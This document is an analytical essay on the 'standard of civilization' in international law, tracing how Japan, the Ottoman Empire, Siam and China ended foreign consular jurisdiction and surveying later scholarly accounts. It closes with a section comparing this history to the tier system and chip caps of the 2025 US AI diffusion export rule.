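Equal treaties also did not bring Japanese people equal treatment abroad. The 1894 British treaty promised each side's subjects full liberty to enter and live in the other's territory, but Article 19 excluded India, Canada, New Zealand, the Australian colonies and several others unless Britain gave notice within two years that they would join. Australian colonies wanted to add restrictions on Japanese immigration before joining. Saionji Kinmochi, the acting foreign minister, objected to the Japanese being lumped together with the Chinese, and in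 1898 the two governments dropped the question. The promises in the American treaty of 1894, as published by govinfo, did not affect either country's laws on the immigration of labourers. The wording was reciprocal, but far more Japanese labourers wanted to enter the United States than Americans wanted to enter Japan.

Japan tried to settle the matter in principle at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference, where it was one of the five principal powers, by asking for a racial equality clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations. Its final draft asked only for an endorsement of the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals, without mentioning race. The proposal won eleven of the seventeen votes in the drafting commission. Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous, although the commission had settled other matters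 by majority. The Australian premier, Billy Hughes, had campaigned against the proposal to protect the "White Australia" immigration policy. In 1924 the US Congress passed an immigration law that shut out Japanese settlers almost completely.

Part of this result is defensible, because international law let every state control immigration, even from other full members. But France and Italy did not face racial exclusion, and Japan had reason to think that governments that accepted it as a legal equal still regarded its people as inferior.

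### The Ottoman Empire, admitted in 1856 and relieved in 1923

The Ottoman Empire received formal admission almost at once, then waited 67 years for the practical benefits. The consular courts there rested on the capitulations, grants by which sultans had allowed European merchants to live under their own consuls since the sixteenth century. The early sultans made these grants from a position of strength, to attract trade. By the nineteenth century, the European powers treated them as rights that the sultan could not withdraw.

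Britain and France fought beside the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the Crimean War. Article 7 of the Treaty of Paris, which ended the war in March 1856, declared the Ottoman government admitted to the advantages of the public law and concert of Europe. The treaty also noted an edict the sultan had issued the month before, which promised his subjects equal treatment whatever their religion. But nobody had yet seen whether officials would carry it out. The alliance explains the timing of the admission better than the edict does, since the settlement was meant to protect the empire from Russia.

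The Ottoman delegate, Âli Pasha, asked the same congress to abolish the capitulations. The other delegates agreed that they needed revision and proposed to discuss them in Constantinople after peace was made, but nothing came of the proposal. The empire adopted a penal code modelled on the French one in 1858 and created new courts, but the consuls kept their jurisdiction. The empire also lacked control over its customs duties and had to obtain the powers' consent before raising the general import duty from 8 to 11 per cent in 1907.

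In September 1914, with Europe at war, the Ottoman government announced that it was unilaterally abolishing the capitulations. Even Germany and Austria-Hungary protested, although the empire was about to enter the war on their side. The victorious Allies provided for the capitulations' return in the Treaty of Sèvres of 1920, but the treaty never took effect. After Turkish nationalist forces defeated the Greek army in 1922, the Allies had to negotiate again. Article 28 of the Treaty of Lausanne, signed on 24 July 1923, abolished the capitulations completely. Turkey agreed to limit its tariff until 1929 and to employ, for at least five years, European legal counsellors who could receive complaints but not judge cases.

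In 1926, three years after foreigners had lost their privileges, Turkey replaced its civil law with a code taken from Switzerland. Its largest reform therefore came after the powers had given up their courts there, which is evidence against the view that they did so because local law had improved.

Cortazzi and colleagues call Japan the first Asian and non-Christian country recognised as a member of the comity of nations, but Oppenheim dated Turkey's membership to 1856. Which country was first depends on what membership requires. Turkey was first by several decades if a declaration by the great powers is enough, but Japan was first if a state also has to govern the foreigners on its own soil.

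### Siam, where land and codes bought back the courts

Siam, now Thailand, signed its first treaty of this kind in 1855 with Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong. The treaty placed British subjects under a British consul and capped import duties at 3 per cent. Other Western countries soon obtained similar terms. As Britain and France took over neighbouring territories, more people in Siam could claim foreign protection, most of them Burmese, Indian, Lao or Cambodian.

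The first relaxation applied only to the north, where treaties of 1874 and 1883 reduced the British consulate's responsibility for Indian and Burmese subjects around Chiangmai. Satow, who was minister in Bangkok before he returned to Tokyo, at first saw this as a model for the whole country. In 1883 he had written a memorandum in favour of accepting Japan's proposals to end Western jurisdiction there. After visiting Chiangmai in early 1886, however, he decided that the Siamese were not ready to administer law to Western satisfaction. Cortazzi and colleagues add that Siam's attempts to follow Japan into treaty revision antagonised him, and that by 1889 he opposed revision even for Japan. He may have been right about the courts he saw in Chiangmai, but they were not evidence about the courts in Tokyo. His change of mind shows how much a state's progress could depend on one official's impressions.

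Siam made its next gains by giving up territory. In 1907 it ceded three provinces to French-ruled Cambodia, and France agreed to place its Asian subjects in Siam under Siamese courts in stages. In 1909 it transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain, which made similar concessions for British subjects. European legal advisers would sit in many of the cases. Siam had also hired foreign jurists to help draft its codes, but it is hard to believe that France and Britain would have agreed when they did without the land.

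Siam joined the Allies in the First World War in 1917 and afterward asked for full revision of its treaties. The United States agreed in 1920. Its treaty ended American consular jurisdiction but allowed American officials to withdraw a case from a Siamese court until five years after Siam had put all its legal codes into force. Francis Sayre, an American law professor who worked for the Siamese government, then toured European capitals, and by 1926 the other powers had accepted much the same terms. The last codes came into force in 1935. New treaties in 1937 removed the remaining restrictions before the five years were up.

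Of the four states, Siam had the clearest conditions in this last stage. A treaty set out what it had to do and how long the foreign power could continue to intervene afterwards. In the meantime, Siam still depended on foreign consuls not to misuse their right to withdraw cases. But after 1920 the test was whether the codes were in force, so no Western government could add a requirement simply by deciding that Siam was not yet civilised enough.

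### China and the promise of 1902

China's treaties of 1842 to 1844 fixed its tariff and gave Britain, the United States and France jurisdiction over their own citizens in China. China opened a permanent legation in London in 1877, and by 1880 it had others in Germany, the United States, France, Russia, Spain and Peru, according to the notes to *China's Entry into International Society* (1991). In 1878 its minister in London attended a meeting of the Association for the Reform and Codification of the Law of Nations. China had therefore met the requirement of regular diplomacy that Gong lists, but its treaties did not change.

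China's position then worsened. In 1900 the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, besieged the foreign legations in Peking with the support of imperial troops, and a Chinese soldier killed the German minister. Lai traces the effect on the textbooks. Lawrence, who had been hopeful about China's admission in 1895, excluded it in 1901 and accepted only Turkey and Japan. The German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that the powers were fighting China outside international law, so they should act humanely to protect their own reputation, not because China had a right to humane treatment. The attack on the legations seriously breached one of the oldest rules of diplomacy, but Japan's massacre at Port Arthur was also serious, and Holland had treated it as an exception to a good record.

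In Article 12 of a commercial treaty signed in September 1902, Britain offered to help China reform its judicial system and to give up British extraterritorial rights there once it was satisfied that Chinese law, its administration and undefined "other considerations" justified this. The United States and Japan made similar promises in 1903. Japan, which had been free of foreign consular courts for only four years, now had its own in China and would help judge whether Chinese law was good enough.

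Chinese governments took the promise seriously. Imperial officials began drafting new codes and brought in Japanese teachers of law. When Sun Yat-sen proclaimed the republic in 1912, he pledged to carry out the duties of a civilised nation "so as to obtain the rights of a civilized state". *The Discipline of International Law in Republican China and Contemporary Taiwan* (Hsieh, 2015) describes how the new government confirmed the old treaties, although it thought them unfair, because it needed recognition and foreign loans. The government also made international law a compulsory subject in the examinations for judges and diplomats. China entered the war on the Allied side in 1917, which ended German and Austrian jurisdiction, but the Paris conference declined to discuss the Allies' own rights in China.

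At the Washington Conference in 1921, the powers agreed to send a commission to examine Chinese justice. Civil war delayed it until January 1926. Twelve of the thirteen governments represented on it held extraterritorial rights in China. In September 1926, the commission reported that military commanders interfered with the courts, that important codes were still missing and that the government did not pay for enough modern courts or judges. It recommended that the powers keep their rights until China had largely fixed these problems, though they could give them up gradually or region by region. The Chinese member, Wang Chung-hui, signed the report but stated that he did not approve of everything in it.

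The commission's criticisms were largely accurate. China had no government that controlled the whole country in 1926, and a warlord could overrule a judge. The inquiry was also genuine, since the commission's members visited courts and prisons and gave credit for some improvements. Its weakness was that no disinterested party took part in the decision. Twelve of the thirteen governments would lose a privilege if China passed, and China could not appeal the result to any court or arbitrator. The report also did not examine how well the consular courts worked, although their defects were a large part of China's complaint.

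Under the Nationalist government, China regained control of its tariffs through treaties signed between 1928 and 1930. It announced that it would end extraterritoriality unilaterally from 1930, then postponed this to January 1932. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 made the government drop the plan. Britain and the United States finally gave up their rights in treaties signed on 11 January 1943, when both were China's allies against Japan. By then Japanese troops occupied Shanghai and most of the other treaty ports, so the British and American courts there had already stopped working. No new commission had reported that Chinese justice was adequate. Later that year the US Congress repealed its ban on Chinese immigration and replaced it with a quota of 105 people a year.

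### Why the foreign courts ended when they did

Historians and jurists have attributed success mainly to legal reform, military strength, or a great power's need for an ally. The dates above count against any explanation based on only one of these.

The evidence that legal reform helped end foreign jurisdiction is strongest for Japan and Siam, where the treaties tied that end to the new codes. Reform also gave Western governments an argument to use against their own merchants. But it did not determine when foreign jurisdiction ended. Japan's criminal code came into force in 1882, twelve years before Britain signed a treaty giving up its jurisdiction there. Turkey and China recovered full jurisdiction while their legal reforms were still incomplete, and China did so during an invasion.

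Military strength mattered to Turkey in 1923, since the Allies had tried to restore the capitulations by treaty and gave up after a Turkish victory. It explains less of Japan's success than people often suppose. The United States Supreme Court called Japan "the last state admitted into the rank of civilized nations" in 1900, and Hsieh connects this rank to the end of extraterritoriality in 1899 and the defeat of Russia in 1905. But Britain signed its treaty with Japan before Japan had fought a large modern war. Victory over China probably made the other powers readier to follow, and it protected what Japan had already gained. Siam succeeded without ever defeating a European power.

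The need for an ally accounts well for the Ottoman admission in 1856 and the treaties with China in 1943. Japan's formal alliance with Britain came only in 1902, though Britain was already worried about Russia in the 1890s. But alliance alone was not enough. The Ottomans kept the capitulations for decades after fighting beside Britain and France, and the Allies kept consular jurisdiction in China after it contributed to the First World War.

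Lai goes further and argues that no standard ever existed, and that governments used vague language about civilisation to cover decisions made for reasons of power. This claim is too strong for Siam after 1920, and Lai underrates how closely Britain linked its withdrawal from Japan to codes and conventions that Japan had to adopt first. The argument is more convincing for the years before a treaty was signed, when a Western government could refuse without giving a reason it would have to stand by later.

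A better explanation is that reform made revision defensible and bargaining power decided when it happened. The Western powers gained from the old treaties every year they stayed in force, so a government seeking revision had to offer them something or make delay risky for them. Japan offered access to its interior, and its politicians increasingly talked of repudiating the treaties. Cortazzi and colleagues suggest that the powers may have been trying to keep Japan within the comity of nations as much as rewarding it. Siam gave up land. Turkey could resume fighting, and in 1943 China was holding down a large Japanese army. Four cases are too few to prove this, and they leave out the many peoples who lost their independence before they could negotiate.

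| | Japan | Ottoman Empire / Turkey | Siam | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the arrangement | 1858 treaties | Grants from the sixteenth century | 1855 Bowring treaty | 1842–44 treaties |
| Main demand | Western-style codes and courts; access to the interior | Reform promised in 1856; no agreed test for ending the capitulations | Modern codes; territory in 1907 and 1909 | Reformed laws and courts, and "other considerations" |
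| Who decided | Each treaty power, with Britain first in 1894 | The European powers | Each treaty power, with the United States first in 1920 | Each treaty power, advised by the 1926 commission |
| Important steps | 1889 constitution; 1894 treaty with Britain | 1856 admission; 1914 abolition, which the powers rejected | 1920 American treaty; last codes in force in 1935 | 1902 British promise; 1926 report |
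| End of foreign jurisdiction | 1899 | 1923 | 1937 | 1943 (Britain and the United States) |
| Control of tariffs | 1911 | 1929 | 1937 | 1928–30 |
| Time from first treaty, or from formal admission for Turkey, to the end of foreign jurisdiction | 41 years | 67 years | 82 years | About 100 years |

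## How the doctrine lost its force and what scholars think it was for

Japan, Turkey, Siam and China each had to bargain for full standing with governments that already had it, but most countries that became independent later did not. Between 1919 and 1960, Western governments gradually gave up the claim that a people had to reach a certain level of civilisation before it could have a state. Scholars disagree about the purpose of that claim, and therefore about whether anything has replaced it.

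### The League's mandates

E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* gives three reasons for the doctrine's decline. Europeans called one another barbarians during the First World War, the atrocities of the Second World War made it hard to speak of a civilised Europe, and colonised peoples revolted against a standard that insulted them. Yet in 1919 the peacemakers first wrote a new ranking into a treaty.

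Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant dealt with Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. It described their peoples as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and entrusted them to "advanced nations", which would govern under three classes of League mandate. Class A covered Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Palestine and Transjordan. The Covenant provisionally recognised these communities as independent nations, but Britain or France would advise them until they could manage alone. Class B covered most of the former German colonies in Africa. The mandatory power governed these directly but had to suppress the slave trade and give other League members equal trading rights. Class C covered South West Africa and several Pacific islands, which the mandatory power could run under its own laws as part of its territory.

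The Permanent Mandates Commission examined the mandatories' annual reports but could not overrule the mandatories. In 1931 it stated that before a mandate could end, the territory needed a settled government that could run essential services, the ability to preserve its independence and keep the peace, adequate revenue, and courts that gave equal justice to all. This list resembles the one Gong later reconstructed from nineteenth-century practice, and it is probably the closest any international body came to writing the standard down. Only Iraq was judged to meet these conditions before the Second World War. It joined the League in 1932, while Britain kept air bases there.

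The lowest class offered little protection. Anghie's *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* describes how Australia administered the Pacific island of Nauru for itself, Britain and New Zealand. Soon after taking control, Australia began mining the island's phosphate despite the inhabitants' opposition, and the mining badly damaged the land. After independence, Nauru took a claim for compensation to the International Court of Justice, and Australia settled in 1993.

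### Statehood without a test of civilisation

The Montevideo Convention, which governments of the Americas signed in 1933, defined a state by four criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. It added that a state exists politically whether or not others recognise it. Oppenheim's conditions had required an applicant to be civilised and the existing members to agree to receive it. The convention bound only its parties, but lawyers elsewhere came to use its definition. The definition did not help colonies, because the colonial power controlled their foreign relations.

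The United Nations Charter of 1945 declared its members equal but left the colonial empires in place. It opened membership to peace-loving states, but existing members still judged whether applicants were able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its consent depend on conditions the Charter did not contain. Japan had no such protection against new conditions in the 1880s, when treaty-port merchants met each reform with a new objection.

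The General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence rejected the remaining justification for delay, stating that lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted for the text and none against, though the United States, Britain and France were among nine that abstained. Such a declaration does not bind states by itself, but it reversed the reasoning behind the mandates, which had treated unreadiness as grounds for delaying independence.

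### "Civilized nations" in Article 38

The old ranking survives in the wording of Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists the law that the court applies. After treaties and custom, the list includes "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". Jurists drafted this phrase in 1920 for the court's predecessor, to give judges something to rely on when no treaty or custom settled a case. Read literally, it would let judges look for common principles in the law of some countries and ignore the rest.

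Judges have mostly declined to read the phrase that way. In *Capitalism As Civilisation*, Tzouvala gives the example of the Soviet judge Krylov, who left out the word "civilized" when he referred to the provision in 1949. Judges Ammoun and Weeramantry later documented the term's imperial origins and argued that it could have no legal meaning.

The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions from the UN body that helps to codify international law, refers to the "community of nations" instead of "civilized nations". The commission's drafting committee took the new wording from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, according to the Council of Europe, adopted the text provisionally. In a comment published by the United Nations, Brazil agreed that the old expression was outdated but worried that the new one might give international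 organisations a part in forming the principles. The commission cannot amend the Statute of the International Court of Justice, so the old expression will stay there whatever the commission decides.

Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, thinks the embarrassment over the word "civilized" in Article 38 misses the larger point, because states also applied the standard through the other sources of law listed there. Western powers obtained their consular courts by treaty and regarded the standard itself as custom. If Fidler is right, deleting the word would change very little.

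### A rule of entry

Gong and Buzan work within the English School of international relations, which distinguishes a system of states from a society of states. States form a system when they have enough contact to affect one another's decisions, and a society when they also accept common rules and institutions. According to E-International Relations, the world had several regional societies when European expansion began, each with rules that reflected its own culture. The European society spread over the others and had to decide on what terms to admit their members.

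Gong compared this to joining a club. According to Fidler's summary, he thought the standard solved two problems. Western governments wanted to protect their citizens' lives and property under unfamiliar legal systems, and they had to decide which countries had legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in international law. Gong expected some standard to persist in any international society with diverse cultures, unequal power and no government above it. Buzan, in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, links the colonial duty to raise "less advanced" peoples to the later duty to give aid to less developed countries.

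The comparison with a club is weakest on how the relationship began. A rejected applicant to a club can walk away, but Japan and China could not, because Western powers had already forced them to trade on fixed terms. Many African peoples faced conquest without ever applying to join. Buzan acknowledges that critics have used the standard of civilization to expose the English School's neglect of colonialism. Treating the standard as a rule of entry also doesn't explain why members would keep a qualified applicant waiting, unless they profited from the delay.

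### A law formed by ranking

Antony Anghie argues that jurists worked out the basic doctrines of international law, above all sovereignty, while trying to account for relations between Europeans and the peoples they colonised. He therefore rejects the assumption that European law was already complete when non-Europeans encountered it. A history that begins with order among sovereign states cannot explain why some societies did not count as sovereign.

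Anghie calls the mechanism the "dynamic of difference". Jurists describe one culture as universal and another as backward, then devise legal techniques to close the gap. Each success reveals further differences to correct, so the process never ends. Anghie finds it as early as the sixteenth century, in the work of the Spanish jurist Francisco de Vitoria, who argued that the peoples of the Americas lacked full legal personality and then derived from natural law a Spanish right to intervene and civilise them. Anghie believes that the mandate system later developed methods of supervision that help explain how the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund deal with poor states. He concludes that former colonies received a weaker sovereignty than European states had.

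*Is Another World Possible?* (2026), a review essay on Anghie and two later historians, agrees that he pays close attention to practical problems of colonial government but finds that he generalizes broadly and relies on secondary sources. His chapter on Vitoria, for instance, draws its picture of the Spanish and the Indians mainly from Vitoria's own writings, which were based on second-hand reports. The other two historians differ from Anghie. Jens Bartelson nearly reverses his account, describing a regional European order that took on imperial features as it spread. Jennifer Pitts shows that eighteenth-century writers disagreed about who belonged to the law of nations, and that the Ottoman Empire had long taken part in European treaty-making.

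Anghie's claim is most convincing for legal devices that Europeans used mainly outside Europe, such as consular courts and the occupation of inhabited land. It is harder to show that the rules European states applied to one another also came from colonial encounters, although Grotius's work for the Dutch East India Company shows that the two were never wholly separate.

### Reform and permanent inferiority

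Ntina Tzouvala sees the standard as a pattern of argument rather than a doctrine that lawyers could repeal. The pattern ties a community's legal standing to how it governs itself, and it swings between two positions. One is the "logic of improvement", in which a community is promised equality if it adopts the institutions of a capitalist economy. The other is the "logic of biology", in which some supposedly unchangeable difference is held to prevent it from ever becoming equal. Lorimer used both. He thought that Japan might qualify in twenty years, but that no reform of government would be enough for Turkey.

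Tzouvala attributes the swing between inclusion and hierarchy to the way capitalism spreads. Investors and traders look for new markets everywhere and need courts, contracts and property rights in each one, which favours inclusion. But capitalism develops unevenly, and richer countries gain from keeping others subordinate. She traces the pattern through the mandates, South Africa's rule over Namibia, the occupation of Iraq after 2003, and the American argument that force is lawful against terrorists in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them.

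The argument has changed over time. In an interview with Völkerrechtsblog, *Relapse into 'Civilisation'?!*, Tzouvala says that references to culture and economic development largely replaced open claims about race. "Improvement" also became more demanding, and in recent decades it required a particular market-oriented form of capitalism, with little of the planning and state intervention that capitalist countries had practised between the 1940s and the 1970s.

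Tzouvala's theory is difficult to prove wrong because the logic of improvement explains why the powers admit a state, and the opposite logic of biology explains why they refuse one. She partly accepts the usual complaint that theories of this kind are too rigid, but answers that the pattern persists while its content changes. According to Rana (2023), in *International law and capitalism*, American scholars have often avoided such economic explanations because they thought them unable to account for the law's flexibility. Rana thinks Tzouvala overcomes this by tracing the flexibility to tensions within capitalism. Even so, her theory does not predict which states will succeed. The economic explanation fits the fixed tariffs of the unequal treaties well but the bans on Japanese immigration less well, since many employers would have welcomed the workers those laws kept out.

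Her theory also counts against some reforms. Rana reports that she opposes letting the Security Council, instead of the American military, decide which states are "unwilling or unable", because she thinks this would keep the same conditional promise under a more respectable judge. That seems too sweeping, because in 1926 China needed a judge with no stake in the result and did not have one.

### What non-European jurists did with the standard

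Arnulf Becker Lorca focuses on jurists from countries such as Japan, the Ottoman Empire, Russia and Argentina, which were independent by the mid-nineteenth century but which the West treated as marginal or less than fully equal. He argues that international law became universal largely because these jurists took it over and changed it. Japanese lawyers argued that their country now met the standard, so its unequal treaties should end. The Argentine Carlos Calvo used European ideas of sovereignty to argue that European powers had no right to intervene in Latin America. Becker Lorca's *Mestizo International Law* also describes how, after 1919, lawyers from these countries used the League and the Montevideo conference to end the standard and codify the rule against intervention.

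In *Agency, Universality, and the Politics of International Legal History*, Özsu (2010) replied to an earlier version of Becker Lorca's argument, which he thinks leaves it unclear whether the jurists used international law as a tool or absorbed it so deeply that it shaped what they wanted. The difference matters because the jurists' freedom to choose depended on their country's strength. Ottoman diplomats at the Congress of Berlin in 1878 represented an empire that had lost a war and could not prevent the loss of much of the Balkans, while Japan's negotiators in 1905 represented a country that had just beaten Russia.

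The jurists also served particular interests. Özsu points out that Turkish-Muslim lawyers who attacked the capitulations were defending their state but also trying to limit the prosperity of the sultan's non-Muslim subjects. Japan used its new standing to make Russia recognise its "paramount political, military, and economic interests" in Korea. These examples largely fit Becker Lorca's history, since they confirm that the jurists could use the standard effectively. But they count against his more hopeful conclusion that their success offers a model for today, because a state that escaped the lower rank often tried to keep its neighbours there.

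### The dispute over modern successors

Fidler argued in 2001 that the standard had returned in the form of human rights, open markets, good governance and democracy. The old requirements have fairly close modern equivalents. Human rights treaties extend to everyone the protection of basic rights that consular courts gave Westerners. The unequal treaties opened ports to foreign merchants, and trade and investment agreements now open whole economies. The old requirement of a competent bureaucracy is now called "good governance".

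Fidler considers the new standard much more intrusive. The old one mainly required a government to keep its international promises and treat foreigners acceptably. It did not require a state to be democratic or to treat its own people as it treated Westerners. Jack Donnelly makes a narrower claim, quoted in an E-International Relations article, that internationally recognised human rights have become "very much like a new international standard of 'civilization'". The same article draws another parallel with the European Union's admission criteria, which require candidates to have democratic institutions and a market economy.

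The main reply is that states now help make the rules. HKW criticises the standard's modern descendants but grants that the fundamental rules of international law are more truly universal because all states, including those of Africa and Asia, have consented to them. The rules also apply to their strongest supporters, at least on paper. European organisations can suspend a European member for violating human rights, whereas China never reviewed the standing of any nineteenth-century power.

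Consent is a better answer to the charge for human rights treaties than for economic conditions. A government can usually stay outside a treaty without losing its income, but one that has run out of foreign currency may be able to borrow only from the IMF, where the largest contributors have the most votes. It consents to the terms of the loan much as China consented to its tariff treaties. The weight of consent depends on whether the government had a tolerable alternative and whether it had any say over who would judge its performance. Fidler does not claim that the parallel explains all of modern international law or endorse everything done in the new standard's name.

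### What one would have to find in a modern regime

Each account treats a different feature of the old standard as essential, so each implies a different test for a modern one.

| Account | What one would have to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Buzan | Existing members control entry to a valuable status, and judge applicants by how far they govern themselves as the members do | The conditions concern only how a buyer will handle a particular product |
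| Anghie | The regime describes some countries as deficient, supervises their correction, and finds new deficiencies when they comply | The requirements stay fixed, and supervision ends once a country meets them |
| Tzouvala | Officials offer equality in return for market-friendly reform, but also treat some countries as unfit whatever they do | Countries that reform do rise, and no country is excluded for something it cannot change |
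| Becker Lorca | The criteria are general enough for lower-ranked states to argue from them, and such arguments sometimes change a ranking or a rule | Placement depends on private bargains, so there is no stated principle to argue from |
| Fidler and Donnelly | Strong states use access to money, markets or membership to change how other governments treat their own people and economies | The affected states helped to make the rules, the rules bind the strong as well, and refusal is affordable |

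Legal standing is the hardest point. Tzouvala defines the standard as linking a community's internal government to its legal personality. A regime that withheld a useful product but did not affect any state's courts, treaties or votes would not meet that definition, however harsh its terms. But Japan's lower rank mattered chiefly because Japan could not try foreigners or set its own tariffs. A looser test would therefore be whether the conditions of access take similar decisions away from the receiving government.

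The tests also need different evidence. Published rules may be enough to show who controls entry and what they require, but Anghie's and Tzouvala's tests need a record of what happened to countries that complied, preferably over many years. In 1890, Japan had a constitution and a parliament but still had foreign courts, and an observer could not have known whether Britain was delaying equality or refusing it for good. Britain agreed to give up its courts in the treaty of 1894, but the question of equality in immigration remained unsettled.

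## How the AI diffusion rule sorted countries and how one could obtain more chips

The United States published the AI diffusion rule's classes, caps and conditions in 41 pages of the Federal Register, its official journal of regulations, whereas nineteenth-century governments had no official text listing what they had to do to gain full standing. Although BIS never enforced the rule, its text shows who would have controlled access to chips, on what conditions, and how far a country could have improved its position.

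### The stated reasons and the timetable

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its case for the rule with an American intelligence assessment from February 2024, which held that AI models could serve military purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS then argued that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. But it also argued that the world can't enjoy the full benefits of AI unless foreign companies can obtain chips in quantity, and that the United States needs to keep its technological lead, which may require American developers to build large data centres abroad.

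The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to reconcile these aims by letting AI spread in stages. It expected the delay to give researchers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest chip clusters and most advanced model weights spread around the world. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, presented the exceptions to the controls as paths for "trusted partners".

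The rule was therefore partly a safety measure and partly a way to protect an American advantage, and BIS did not say which limits served which purpose. This matters to a country that wants to move to a higher tier, because its government can reduce the risk of diversion by policing borders and companies better, but no reform will remove the worry that the country might catch up with the United States.

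The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment on it. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. BIS said it wanted to give them time to study the rule and respond. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public beforehand, so foreign governments had no formal chance to comment before BIS put them in a class. BIS had received 67 comments when the comment period closed in mid-May.

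### Three classes of country

The word "tier" does not appear in the rule. The labels come from commentators, including the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

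Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, an existing list in the export regulations. *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the group as the jurisdictions under a US arms embargo. The tier covered about two dozen destinations, including Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

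Tier 2 covered everywhere else, about 150 countries according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).

| Class | Treatment of orders for advanced chips | Reason given for a country's place |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No licence for companies based there, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain rules | Two general tests, with no findings on individual countries |
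| Tier 2 | Notice only for small orders; probable approval of larger ones up to a national cap; denial beyond it, except for approved companies | None; the class was whatever remained |
| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Carried over from earlier controls |

The Bureau of Industry and Security based Tier 1 on two tests: each country's government measures against diversion, and an "ecosystem" that encouraged firms to use advanced AI in the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. In a later passage on model weights, the Bureau justifies the same list with a second test that refers to economic benefits instead of security interests.

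BIS did not show how any of the 18 partners met these tests or explain why a Tier 2 country had failed them. Polish or Indian officials therefore could not learn from the rule whether they needed better export controls or a closer relationship with the United States. An outsider could check the first test, because it concerns what a government does, but the second depends largely on an American judgement about whose interests coincide with America's.

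A country's class also applied to its companies abroad. A company based in India that ran a data centre in France could not use the Tier 1 exception, although a French company could. This exclusion was still in federal regulations in August 2026, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows. The Indian company would have needed a licence, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of approval because the chips were going to France. A Chinese company faced a presumption of denial wherever it built a data centre.

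Tier 1 companies had to help enforce the tiers. To receive chips without a licence, a buyer had to promise not to pass them to a company from outside Tier 1 without American permission, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million units of processing performance, roughly 16,000 leading chips, the exporter had to send these promises to BIS.

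### How the rule reached chips made abroad

A cap on American exports would have meant little if Tier 2 countries could have ordered the same chips from a factory in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closed that route. It brought a foreign-made product under US export law when three conditions held:

1. The product was an advanced chip above a stated level of performance, or a computer or component containing one.
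2. It was the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it came from a plant that was itself such a product. It was enough for a major component of the plant, such as an important machine, to meet this description.
3. The parties knew that it was going to a destination that the rule covered.

The first two conditions already existed. Until January 2025, the third covered a limited set of countries of concern and companies based in some of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced the list of destinations with the word "worldwide".

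Before the change, this part of US law did not cover a Taiwanese factory's sale of such a chip to a buyer in Brazil. Under the new wording, the sale needed a licence or an exception, and Brazil's cap applied. BIS added a similar rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models if developers abroad had trained them on controlled chips.

The rule applied to more than exports from the United States. It also let the United States set terms for sales from other countries, even when the seller's own government might have been willing to allow them. It did not cover chips made without American technology. Brookings argued that the limits would push countries towards computing systems from outside the United States, which would eventually have weakened the restrictions.

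### What the cap allowed

The rule measured chip quantities in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that were unusually powerful for their size.

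A Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this with 50,000 advanced chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

Suppose a Brazilian data-centre company orders 20,000 H100s, which total 316 million TPP, or 40 per cent of Brazil's cap. The exporter applies for a licence and attaches the purchase order, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval. Other buyers in Brazil who need a licence then share the remaining 474 million TPP, about 30,000 chips, until the end of 2027. A second company's order for 35,000 would put Brazil about 5,000 chips over its cap. BIS would deny applications once the country had reached the limit.

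The cap applied to chips installed since the start of the rule. Chips that Brazil had bought before 2025 did not count toward it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. Because the limit was set in TPP, it allowed fewer chips if they were more powerful. A country that bought chips twice as powerful as the H100 could have only 25,000 of them.

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so India, with more than a billion people, could receive no more chips under it than Malta. A per-person limit would have been harder to defend on security grounds, because BIS feared clusters large enough to train a leading model, which are equally dangerous in a small country. But the uniform cap restricted large economies much more, since many hospitals, banks and universities there might want their own chips. The rule also gave the country's government no role in dividing the cap among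 buyers. Companies placed orders, exporters applied for licenses, and BIS counted the approved chips against the cap.

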